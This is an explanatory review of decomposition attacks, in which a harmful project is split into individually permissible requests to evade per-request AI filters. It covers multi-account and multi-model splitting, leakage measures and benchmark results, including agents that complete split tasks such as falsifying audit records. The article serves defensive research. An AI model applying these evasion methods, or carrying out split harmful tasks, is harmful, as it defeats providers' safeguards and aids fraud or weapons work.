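# Misuse of AI Split Across Many Individually Harmless Requests

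## What does it mean to split a dangerous project into harmless requests?

Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller requests and combining the answers. People routinely use AI systems this way. For example, a programmer might ask for one function at a time and then assemble the program. Decomposition becomes a form of misuse when someone uses individually acceptable requests to get help with a dangerous project that the AI system's provider would refuse to support as a whole.

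*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of the problem for large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and called the technique "mosaic prompts". The paper also pointed out that Isaac Asimov had found the same loophole in his fictional laws of robotics decades before. In his example, several robots are forbidden to harm humans, but each carries out a step that seems innocent to it, and together the steps poison someone.

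### How providers check a request

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some also use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users send and what the model writes back. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a set of classifiers for Fable 5, a model in the company's Claude family. They look for requests for restricted biology work and for harmful outputs. When a classifier flags either, a less capable model answers instead.

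An older Anthropic system used one classifier to check the input and another to check the output without seeing the input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces these with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. In the final version, a test that takes very little compute screens every exchange using the model's internal activity, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a test that takes more. That system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or about one exchange in two thousand.

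Though more refined, this is still a per-request check, a decision to answer or refuse based only on the current request or conversation. Reading one exchange more carefully reveals nothing about earlier exchanges or those of other customers. Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers and safety training, so it does not rely on the per-request check alone.

### A harmless example

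A company keeps a pay database that returns only averages over groups, so that no employee can look up what a colleague earns. One department has five members. Somebody asks for the department's average salary and gets 60 (in thousands). The same person asks for the average among the four members who have been there longer than a year, and gets 55. Five salaries averaging 60 add up to 300. Four averaging 55 add up to 220. The fifth member, who joined recently, therefore earns

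5 × 60 − 4 × 55 = 80.

The rules permitted both answers. A manager drawing up a budget might want the first figure, and someone studying pay rises might want the second. Neither contains anybody's salary, but together they reveal what one person earns, which the averages-only rule was meant to protect.

Computer scientists studied this in the 1970s and 1980s as the inference problem. In 1979 Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* that a database can reveal one person's record even if it refuses questions about groups that are very small or include nearly everyone. They imagined a college with twelve employees and a database that answers only questions about groups of two to ten. Only one record matches "female professor of computer science", so the database refuses a direct question about her pay. But it will answer that the five women together earn $90,000, and that the four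 women who are not computer science professors together earn $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is her salary. They concluded that even limits severe enough to make the database useless for statistics would not secure the records.

Some defences of that period kept a record of earlier questions. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, distinguished these audit-based controls from "memoryless" ones. Stateful monitors differ from per-request checks in the same way, because they judge a request together with earlier requests. For sums, an audit can be exact. One algorithm that Denning and Schlorer reviewed stores the history of answered questions as a matrix and detects when the next answer would reveal one individual's data. No such calculation exists for requests in ordinary language, so deciding whether ten answers about chemistry add up to something dangerous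 takes judgement. Even for databases, *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2014) lists two problems with keeping a record: the computing burden of tracking past questions, and collusion, where two users ask one question each and share the answers.

Database researchers could also protect individual records by making answers slightly inaccurate. In *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, Denning proposed computing every average from a random sample of the matching records. This barely changes the average of a large group, but it makes it unreliable to infer one person's record by subtracting the results of overlapping queries. AI providers mostly lack this option because customers would leave a chat assistant that gave them all slightly wrong code.

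### Spreading the pieces over conversations, accounts or models

The salary trick works because nobody looks at the two questions together. With a chat assistant, the simplest way to keep the pieces apart is to start a new conversation for each one, which is the form that Glukhov and colleagues described. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can ensure that each answer is acceptable, but it has no access to the other answers or the plan for combining them. The provider still has all the pieces in one customer's history, so a stateful monitor could examine them together.

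Spreading the pieces over several accounts breaks up that history. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a test version built with AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. A coordinating model held the full objective and gave narrow jobs to agents that could not see it, each working in a separate context that stood in for a separate user account. How much this hides depends on whether the accounts are linkable, meaning that the provider can tell they belong to the same person or group. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the requests that a provider can group together from the people who pool the answers. One person may hold six accounts that the provider cannot connect, and ten people with no connection to each other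 may share one office account.

An adversary can also send the pieces to different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) observes that many harmful tasks combine hard but innocent parts with easy but objectionable ones. A capable model that refuses harmful requests can do the hard parts, and a weaker model that doesn't refuse can do the rest. The weaker model can also propose the split. In the automated version of the experiment, it wrote harmless tasks related to the original, the stronger model solved them, and the weaker model then used those solutions to attempt the original task.

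In the salary case, a pocket calculator plays the role of the weak model. It holds no information about anyone's pay, but it will subtract any two numbers, and the subtraction happens outside the database. Jones and colleagues used models from 2024 and earlier, which are now outdated, but newer tests divide the work the same way. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues combined this division of labour with the separate contexts, using a weaker model with downloadable weights to direct stronger ones.

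### When a set of requests counts as an attack

Many harmful projects involve some innocent questions, so the definition has to be narrower. Sun and colleagues require that every piece be permissible when judged alone and be something innocent users also ask for. No single piece may be sufficient on its own, and the combination must be harmful. For their experiments, they added that the provider's model must refuse the task when asked for it outright, and that the attacker's own model must be unable to finish it without the provider's help. These additions rule out tasks that don't need a strong model.

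The most important requirement is that innocent users also want the same pieces of help. Sun and colleagues assembled 91 tasks that together need 365 distinct pieces of functionality, about four per task. They then collected 11,393 matched benign requests, in which innocent users ask for those same pieces, roughly thirty for each. A provider that blocks a piece blocks these users as well as the attacker. The pieces are therefore dual-use requests, whose answers serve both ordinary and harmful purposes. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful cases of the riskier dual-use work differ only in context, meaning who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The text of a request seldom shows either, and Sun and colleagues argue that better classification of single requests cannot remove the ambiguity.

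Other researchers test "permissible" more loosely. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) is a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which an automated system split into between three and nine subtasks each, with an average of six. Three guard models not used to build the benchmark judged each subtask without seeing the other subtasks or the parent task, and the researchers compared a sample of 150 verdicts with human ones. This is decent evidence that the subtasks look benign, but it doesn't establish that ordinary users make such requests. That condition is harder to meet, and when it is met, blocking the requests also turns away ordinary users. Actual splits also fall short of the ideal, and models refuse some of the subtasks.

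Splitting a dangerous project into harmless requests matters only when the answers supply something the asker lacked, and when the asker knows, or can find out, how they fit together. For example, any text can be requested one letter at a time, and no provider refuses to print a letter. But as Glukhov and colleagues pointed out, a person who knows which letters to request already has the text.

### How this differs from a jailbreak

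A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce an output its developers trained it to refuse, and a good enough filter could in principle catch that output. Decomposition splits a dangerous project into harmless requests, so it doesn't need any such output. Jones and colleagues concluded that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm without writing anything malicious.

Success against jailbreaks therefore does not carry over to split requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system of Cunningham and colleagues and found no single jailbreak that made it answer all eight test questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. This strong result has little bearing on a person who asks none of those questions.

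Some jailbreaks superficially resemble decomposition. An attacker may scatter fragments of one forbidden question through a long prompt and have the model reassemble it. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks like this that got past the older filters, but they noted that the attacks often become detectable once the model starts to answer, because it reassembles the fragments in its reply. In decomposition, the attacker combines the pieces outside the system, where no filter runs.

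A multi-turn jailbreak also differs from a decomposed task, because it includes an answer that the model would have refused to give at the outset. The conversation opens innocuously and leads to that answer turn by turn, so anyone who reads the transcript to the end can see the harm. The borderline case is a person who asks for all the pieces of a decomposed task in one conversation. Each answer is acceptable on its own, but a filter that reads the whole conversation has all the information it needs to detect the misuse, and the ordinary monitor in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' tests caught nearly all attacks of this kind.

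### Measuring the help and the detection

Uplift is the rise in an attacker's success rate over what the attacker could achieve without the strong model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, write it as a subtraction:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share of them that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly. If the weak model completes 5 tasks out of 50 and the two models combined complete 30, the uplift is 60% minus 10%, or 50 percentage points. Easy tasks limit how much uplift the measure can show. If the weak model already completes 45 of the 50, the uplift can be at most 10 percentage points. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that web searches and unguarded models were enough to solve most existing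 safety tests.

The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw before any other tool did would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today gives them nothing because every scanner already detects it.

The two basic measures of a monitor are recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false positive rate, the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags. Both depend on what counts as a case. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues count an attack as caught if the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests, but they count false positives by conversation. Sun and colleagues report one false positive rate for matched benign requests and another for unrelated traffic. Separate rates are useful because a monitor can leave nearly all users unaffected and still block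 most of the people who have a legitimate need for exactly what the attacker wants.

How far a provider can trust a flag depends on the monitor's recall, its false positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful. Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. In a test with 100 harmful conversations and 1,000 innocent ones, it raises 90 correct flags and 10 false ones. With 10,000 innocent conversations, the false flags rise to 100 and outnumber the correct ones. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues ran their simulations at these two ratios of innocent to harmful conversations, ten to one and a hundred to one. If only one conversation in ten thousand is harmful, the same monitor raises about 10,000 false flags for every 90 correct ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

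## Could a better check on each single request stop it?

A better per-request check can stop more jailbreaks and slow decomposition, but it cannot stop decomposition altogether unless it also withholds answers that innocent users want. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues introduced mosaic prompts and argued that no filter can recognise every harmful text, and that even if one could, people could combine permitted answers into forbidden results. In 2024, a largely overlapping team proposed a way to measure what an attacker learns from permitted answers, and proved that limiting this makes a model less useful.

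### Why no filter catches everything

The 2023 paper treats a filter as a simple rule. The provider defines a set of permitted texts, and the filter passes those unchanged and replaces anything else with a permitted text, such as a refusal. Some filters check only form, such as whether a text contains words on a list. Others check meaning, such as whether a text explains how to commit a crime. Most of the argument is about filters that check meaning.

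Language models write programs, and no filter can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless. This follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, such as harmfulness, unless all programs have that property or none do. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. But working out what a program will do is also hard in practice, which is why detecting malware remains difficult.

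Another proof covers filters that read only the model's output. If the user and the model share a code that the filter lacks, an innocent-looking output could be a forbidden text in encoded form. A filter that had to block forbidden content in every possible encoding would therefore have to block everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code accurately, and it doesn't cover filters that also read the user's request, such as the exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) addresses filters that read requests. It proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from benign ones.

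These worst-case results show that some texts will defeat a filter, but attackers may not be able to find those texts. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, the conference version of the 2023 paper, make this point about their own use of Rice's theorem and accept that demanding a filter with no exceptions may be too cautious. An imperfect filter can still block nearly all the harmful requests people actually send.

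Composition is the more serious problem, because it doesn't depend on the filter making a mistake. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a permitted piece and S, which a per-request check has no access to, is the structure that joins the pieces. The most complete remedy they describe is to restrict the model to a pre-approved list of answers and check every combination in advance. But even a list of 1,000 answers offers more than eight trillion ways to choose five, and a model that can give only 1,000 answers is little more than a lookup table.

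### Forcing an answer and inferring one

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to force the model to produce a forbidden output, for example with a jailbreak, and either gets one or doesn't. An inferential adversary tries to learn something forbidden from the answers the model does give, and succeeds to the extent that they make the forbidden conclusion more believable.

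The person in the salary example is an inferential adversary. The database was secure against a security adversary because it never printed the newcomer's salary, but the person could still work out the figure from what it did print. Safety tests that count forbidden outputs don't detect this kind of failure.

### Measuring what an attacker learns

To measure inference, the 2024 paper uses multiple-choice questions and treats the right answer to each as forbidden knowledge. The researchers record the probability that the attacker's own model gives to the right answer before and after it questions the target model. They then calculate the "impermissible information leakage":

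leakage = p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)]

An attacker who knows nothing about a question with four options gives the right answer a probability of 0.25. If the target's answers raise this to 0.90, the leakage, using natural logarithms, is 0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.25), or about 1.15.

The logarithm on its own is a standard measure of information, but it depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. That is why the formula also multiplies by the final belief:

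| Before | After | Logarithm alone | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so the logarithm treats them as equal. But an attacker at 0.9 is fairly sure of the right answer, while an attacker at 0.009 still thinks that answer is almost certainly wrong. With the weighting, the leakage is 1.98 for the first rise and 0.02 for the second.

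The last row describes an expert who was already 90% sure and gains almost nothing. Like uplift, the measure excludes whatever the attacker had without the target model. It also captures gains that counting right answers would miss. If an attacker's best guess was already correct and their confidence in it rises from 0.4 to 0.9, their answer doesn't change, but the leakage is 0.73.

Glukhov and colleagues count only the attacker's belief in the forbidden answer. They see no safety problem if the target's answers leave the attacker confident of something false, even though the attacker's beliefs have changed a great deal.

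### The test against a standard jailbreak

The questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues selected 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a filter model, Llama Guard, flagged as unsafe, so asking them directly would have failed. The target was Llama 3.1 70B, with filters on its input and output. In each attack, a much smaller model wrote two rounds of three sub-questions, collected the answers and chose an option. For comparison, the same attacking models ran PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting a prompt until the target gives a clear answer.

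| Attacking model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decomposition | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

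Decomposition leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons and set off fewer flags. The difference in leakage was statistically significant in all but Mistral on chemistry (p = 0.32). The researchers suggest that PAIR did worse because its prompts had two conflicting goals, getting past the filters and drawing a clear answer to a forbidden question. Decomposition can gain a little from every reply. Because it sets off so few flags, a provider that bans users after several flags would rarely notice these attacks. With Llama as the attacker, the biology questions produced about one flag in every 33 attacks.

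The published version, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), expanded the test to 744 questions, including some on cybersecurity, with four target models and three attacking models. Decomposition again leaked more than PAIR. On one biology question, the attacking model initially gave the right answer a probability of 10% and a wrong one 84%. After three sub-questions, it gave the right answer a probability of 98.5%, a leakage of about 2.25.

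One of the four target models had undergone unlearning, extra training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Unlearning cut the model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 82% to 44%, but decomposition remained about as effective. This may be because the sub-questions drew on ordinary knowledge that unlearning left in place. However, the team lacked the resources to tune the unlearning for this model, so a better version might have done more.

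Decomposition also failed in many cases. Some sub-questions left out context that the target needed, especially in cybersecurity, where many questions concerned a particular piece of code. More capable attacking models would probably avoid that mistake. Some forbidden questions asked for a single fact, such as a quantity, that nobody could work out from other facts, and the attacking model just asked the same question again. A per-request check can protect such a fact, but it is much weaker when people can work out the forbidden answer from ordinary knowledge.

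The test is good evidence that permitted answers leak, but it is weak evidence of real danger. Subject experts had not considered the WMDP questions and answers explicitly dangerous. The multiple-choice format also shows the attacker the right answer among the options, and choosing it is much easier than carrying out a project. The models date from 2024 and are outdated. Researchers have since tested whole tasks, and Sun and colleagues found that none of ten defences stopped split tasks while keeping wrongful blocks within their limits.

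### A guaranteed limit and its price

Protection against inferential adversaries requires a limit on how much the answers leak. The 2024 paper proposes a mechanism called randomised response, adapted from a method that protects people's privacy in surveys. With probability t, the system returns the model's answer. The rest of the time it returns a blank, which teaches the attacker nothing. If L is the most that any one unprotected answer could leak on average, and ε is the most the provider will accept, the provider sets

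t = ε / L

or t = 1 if L is already below ε. Suppose L is 1.15 and the provider accepts 0.23. Then t is 0.2, and the system leaves four out of five questions unanswered. Blanks are also useless to innocent users, so the model's usefulness to them falls to a fifth of what it was. The paper proves that usefulness always falls to the fraction t wherever the provider applies the mechanism.

When an attacker can ask several questions, the provider has to limit each answer more strictly, so the system answers fewer questions. In the most favourable case, the limits on individual answers add up. To keep six answers within a total of 0.23, the provider would have to limit each to about 0.038, and the system would answer one question in thirty.

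In less favourable cases, even that isn't enough. The general bound for k questions is

total leakage ≤ kε + dependence between the answers

where the dependence is what the answers reveal about one another once the forbidden fact is fixed. The salary example shows why this term matters. The average for all five employees reveals only a little about the newcomer's pay, and the average for the other four reveals nothing about it if the salaries are unrelated. But for any given newcomer's salary, each average determines the other, so the dependence is strong. The bound then leaves room for the two answers to reveal the salary together, however little each reveals alone.

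A better mechanism might waste fewer answers than random blanks do, but it would still face a trade-off. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a mechanism keeps leakage below ε, an innocent user can learn at most ε plus two other amounts from an answer. The first is the information the user wants that can't be worked out from the forbidden knowledge. The second is information that would make an attacker more confident of permitted answers.

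How much this limits users depends on what they want to learn. Someone asking a chemistry assistant about baking wants knowledge almost unrelated to the forbidden facts, so the allowance is large and the ceiling makes no practical difference. Someone who wants the same knowledge as the attacker gets no allowance for separate knowledge, and can learn little more than ε unless the answer also steers attackers towards permitted conclusions. The limit therefore mainly affects people who send matched benign requests, and the theorem doesn't imply that a safe model must be useless in general.

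### What the guarantee assumes

To apply the guarantee, a provider needs a list of forbidden questions and their answers. A multiple-choice test supplies one, but nobody has a complete list for the real world. If a dangerous project depends on something nobody has discovered yet, no list can include it.

The provider also needs to limit the number of questions, because any fixed leakage per answer eventually adds up to a large amount. But a person can restart the count by opening new accounts. Sun and colleagues analyse a related limitation of monitors that keep a history.

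Finally, the provider has to make assumptions about what attackers already believe. An attacker who at first gives the right answer a one-in-a-thousand chance and ends up certain of it has a leakage of 6.9, about five times that of an attacker who starts at one in four. The guarantee covers the worst case among the attackers that the provider considers, so planning for very ignorant attackers can mean more blanks for everyone. This extra caution seems misplaced, since a complete novice may be the least able to use the answer. The formula also treats a trivial fact and a catastrophic one alike unless the provider sets different limits for them.

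These problems weaken the proposed defence more than they weaken the criticism of filters. Without the list, the question limit and the assumptions about beliefs, a provider cannot certify that leakage is low, but an attacker can still combine the answers. Such a guarantee seems unachievable for a general-purpose assistant.

### Filters that only raise the cost

Providers can make an attack harder without guaranteeing that it will fail. The proofs don't establish how much time, skill and money an attacker needs to get past a good filter, and filters have improved considerably since the 2023 paper. An early version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 2026 version, by Cunningham and colleagues, has a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. It adds 3.5% to computing costs, compared with 150% for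 their exchange classifier on its own.

Filters can therefore now block forbidden outputs with little burden on users or providers. This does not contradict the trade-off that Glukhov and colleagues proved, because these filters do not limit what people can infer from permitted answers. The filters can still help indirectly, because an attacker who cannot get the whole answer at once has to find a workable split, get each piece past the filter and put the results together correctly.

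Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, offer a way to estimate part of this cost. If each answer leaks I bits about what an attacker wants to learn, reaching an error rate of δ takes at least

log₂(1/δ) / I

queries. For an error rate of 1%, the attacker needs about 6.6 bits. That means at least 7 queries at one bit per answer, 67 at a tenth of a bit, and 665 at a hundredth. Kaneko and Baldwin studied attacks on models in general, not decomposition in particular, and the formula gives only a minimum. But it suggests that a filter can be worth having even if every answer still leaks something.

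Extra requests may not deter an attacker who has automated the work, because each one takes so little effort, but they do leave more evidence. An attacker who needs 67 requests gives the provider many more chances to notice a pattern than one who needs seven. A check that examines each request separately cannot use that evidence.

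## How much does splitting a task help an attacker in controlled tests?

Splitting a task helps a lot when the strong model refuses the whole task and the attacker's own model can't do it. It helps much less when either condition fails. The leakage tests in the previous section measured how much an attacker learns from permitted answers, while the tests below measure how often an attacker succeeds. Most of the tests below also compare that success rate with what the attacker could achieve by other means.

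### A strong model and a weak model together

Jones and colleagues queried their models in April and May 2024, so their results are dated. In the main experiment, the attacker wanted a working program with a particular security flaw. A real attacker might add such a flaw to a public software project and exploit it later. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the test, wrote 100 programming exercises and listed three possible flaws for each, which made 300 tasks.

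For each task, a strong model wrote an ordinary secure program and a weak model then added the flaw. The experiment combined three strong models with five weak ones. A program counted as a success only if GPT-4, which had no other role in the experiment, judged that it both did its job and contained the flaw.

In one baseline, the attacker asked a single model for the flawed program outright. In the other, the attacker split the task in the same way but gave both parts to the same model. The second baseline separates the effect of splitting from the effect of adding a strong model.

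| Weak model | Alone, asked outright | Alone, task split | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 0% in both baselines because it refused every time. The best-known result is for Llama 2 70B, which rose from about 3% to 43%. Splitting alone accounts for almost none of that increase, and Llama's refusals don't explain it either. Llama refused 46% of the outright requests but only 3% of the split ones, and it still nearly always failed when the task was split. It would add a flaw to a program, but it couldn't write a good enough program to add it to.

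The other rows show that the gain depends heavily on which models are paired. Llama 2 13B refused 84% of the time even when Opus had written the program, so it was of little use to an attacker. Mixtral could already do a quarter of the tasks alone, and adding Opus raised its success rate by only six percentage points.

Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow as both kinds of model improve, because success rates tended to be higher when either model was better. Success rates probably will rise, but uplift may not, since a better weak model also raises the baseline.

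For tasks with no obvious harmless part, the researchers used the automated method described earlier, in which the weak model proposes the split. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Opus, while Mistral 7B reached at most 6.2% with any strong model.

In a final experiment, the attacker wrote tweets meant to lower a user's opinion of a politician, and GPT-4 played the user. Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3% of the time when asked for the tweets directly, 68.0% when it split the task and did every part itself, and 71.7% when it split the task with Opus. The combined method beat the direct request by 24 points, but splitting the task without Opus was enough to gain 21 of them. When the tweets had to work on two users at once, the success rates were 17.7%, 25.3% and 33.7%, and Opus accounted for about half the gain. Evaluators can therefore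 overestimate the strong model's contribution if they don't also test the weaker model splitting the task by itself.

### Questions that are hard, refused and answerable

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues criticized this work for not comparing decomposition with established jailbreaks, and for using example tasks that later models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did not refuse. An attacker has no need to split a task that a model will do when asked directly. The second criticism also applies to the leakage tests of Glukhov and colleagues, which drew on the WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of those without refusing, and splitting such questions produced worse final answers than asking them directly.

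*Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* (BSD) is their attempt at a fairer test. They wanted questions that a weak model can't answer, that a safety-trained strong model refuses, and that a strong model could answer if it were willing. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more harmful, and three filters then removed most of them:

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes candidates | 4,800 |
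| Three strong models that rarely refuse agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refuses the question | 1,227 |
| Weak models get it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 biology questions |

An appendix gives a different starting count, 7,500 candidates over three rounds, but the same final 50.

The last filter removed about 96% of the questions that Claude had refused. Some of the weak models' right answers must have been lucky guesses, but it seems a weak model could already answer most of the questions the strong model refused, at least in multiple-choice form. The 50 remaining questions appear to test real ability. Across ten models, scores on them closely tracked general ability in biology (a rank correlation of 0.94), while scores on WMDP's biology questions barely did (0.11).

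The attacker used Qwen2.5-7B, a small, downloadable model that did no better than guessing on these questions. It split each question, sent the pieces to the strong model and chose an option after reading the replies. An improved version used more pieces and a copy of Qwen trained on harmless questions to split them better. The test compared four kinds of jailbreak on equal terms, with at most twelve calls to the strong model per question.

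| Strong model | Asked outright | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

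The GPT-5 result is striking, but the rise from 1.3% to 50.6% isn't the uplift. GPT-5 scored 1.3% because it refused, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Uplift is the improvement on the weak model's own score, which here is about the 25% that anyone would get by guessing among four options. That gives

50.6% − 25% ≈ 26 percentage points,

or roughly half of what the jump from 1.3% suggests. The gain shrinks a little more against the kind of baseline that Jones and colleagues used. When Qwen answered the pieces itself, with no strong model, it scored between 28% and 33%, so GPT-5's answers were worth about 20 points.

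By the same comparison, jailbreaks helped even less. The best one scored 18.7% against GPT-5, which is worse than random guessing, so it gave the attacker no advantage.

GPT-5 also refused about half of the pieces. Many of these splits weren't clean decompositions by the strict definition in the first section, because some of the pieces were not acceptable on their own. The refusals still hindered the attacker, and an attacker who split the questions more skilfully might have scored higher.

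### Where splitting gained little

Decomposition clearly beat the best jailbreak only on GPT-5 and o3. It was slightly ahead on GPT-4o and about level on the two Claude models. A jailbreak did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. Those two models already answered most of the questions when asked outright, so decomposition had few refusals to get around. It raised o3-mini's score by only about four points.

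An attacker may still prefer decomposition even when a jailbreak works equally well, because the pieces are harder for a filter to recognise. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues gave a standard filter, Llama Guard, pairs of prompts, one from a harmful BSD question and one from an ordinary WMDP question. It ranked the prompt from the harmful question as more harmful 71% of the time for jailbreaks and 60% for decomposed pieces, where chance would give 50%. After training on examples of these attacks, it reached 89% and 76% respectively. The team had more success with a defence that monitors single accounts by remembering each user's most suspicious requests.

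The most important negative result concerns the attacker's own model. Qwen2.5-7B is very weak, and the researchers repeated the test with much stronger open-weight models in its place:

| Attacker's model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

GPT-5 did not improve Qwen3-235B's score. Llama gained 37 points with GPT-5, but it started low partly because it refused many of the questions. An attacker can remove refusals from an open-weight model with modest extra training, a fact Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues rely on when they describe the threat. The 37-point gain therefore probably overstates how much a determined attacker would benefit.

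Gains were also modest on a separate set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because strong models refuse such questions less often.

These results suggest that uplift shrinks as the gap closes between the best guarded model and the best model an attacker can run freely. The researchers argue that a guarded model could still help an attacker who has an equally capable one. The provider may run it a hundred times faster or connect it to tools and private data, and two models of similar strength may be good at different things. These arguments are reasonable, but the BSD experiments don't test them.

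### Agents that carry out whole tasks

*Hidden in Plain Sight* introduced DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 tasks that are closer to real projects than multiple-choice questions are. AI agents work in a simulated company with a code repository, a database, a chat service and file storage. The tasks include falsifying audit records, tampering with invoices and stealing data. The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, each a plan of steps that depend on one another, and software filled in the details to produce the full set. Audit tampering and financial crime make up almost half of the tasks.

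Each agent received every task in two forms. The whole form stated the harmful goal in a single prompt. The split form gave the agent the subtasks one at a time, an average of six per task, and the researchers cleared its conversation history after each one. Only changes to the company's files and systems carried over. A task counted as completed if the final state passed every check, such as whether a particular record was in the database. It counted as refused if the agent declined any part of it.

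| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

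Refusals fall substantially for every agent, and they fall in all eight categories of harm. This is the best evidence in the benchmark because it covers models released in 2026 and doesn't depend on fine judgements about answer quality.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused more of the split tasks than the other five agents did, and completed fewer than all of them except Qwen3-Coder-30B. Only part of their lower completion rates reflects progress in safety. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and extra refusals account for at most 11 of those points. Opus 5's was 25 points lower than Haiku 4.5's, and refusals account for at most 8. In the remaining cases the agents tried and failed. After reading the agents' logs, the researchers attributed these failures to overthinking. They ran each of these two models only once.

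For each of the seven agents, execution errors caused between 68% and 97% of the failures on split tasks. More capable agents may therefore complete more of these tasks unless they also get better at refusing.

As a control, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with its refusals removed. It attempted all 253 whole tasks and completed none, so the attacker in this test needs a more capable model. But the researchers didn't test Llama on the split versions, and experiments by Jones and colleagues show that splitting makes a task easier as well as less suspicious. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks, yet splitting the tasks doubled its completions.

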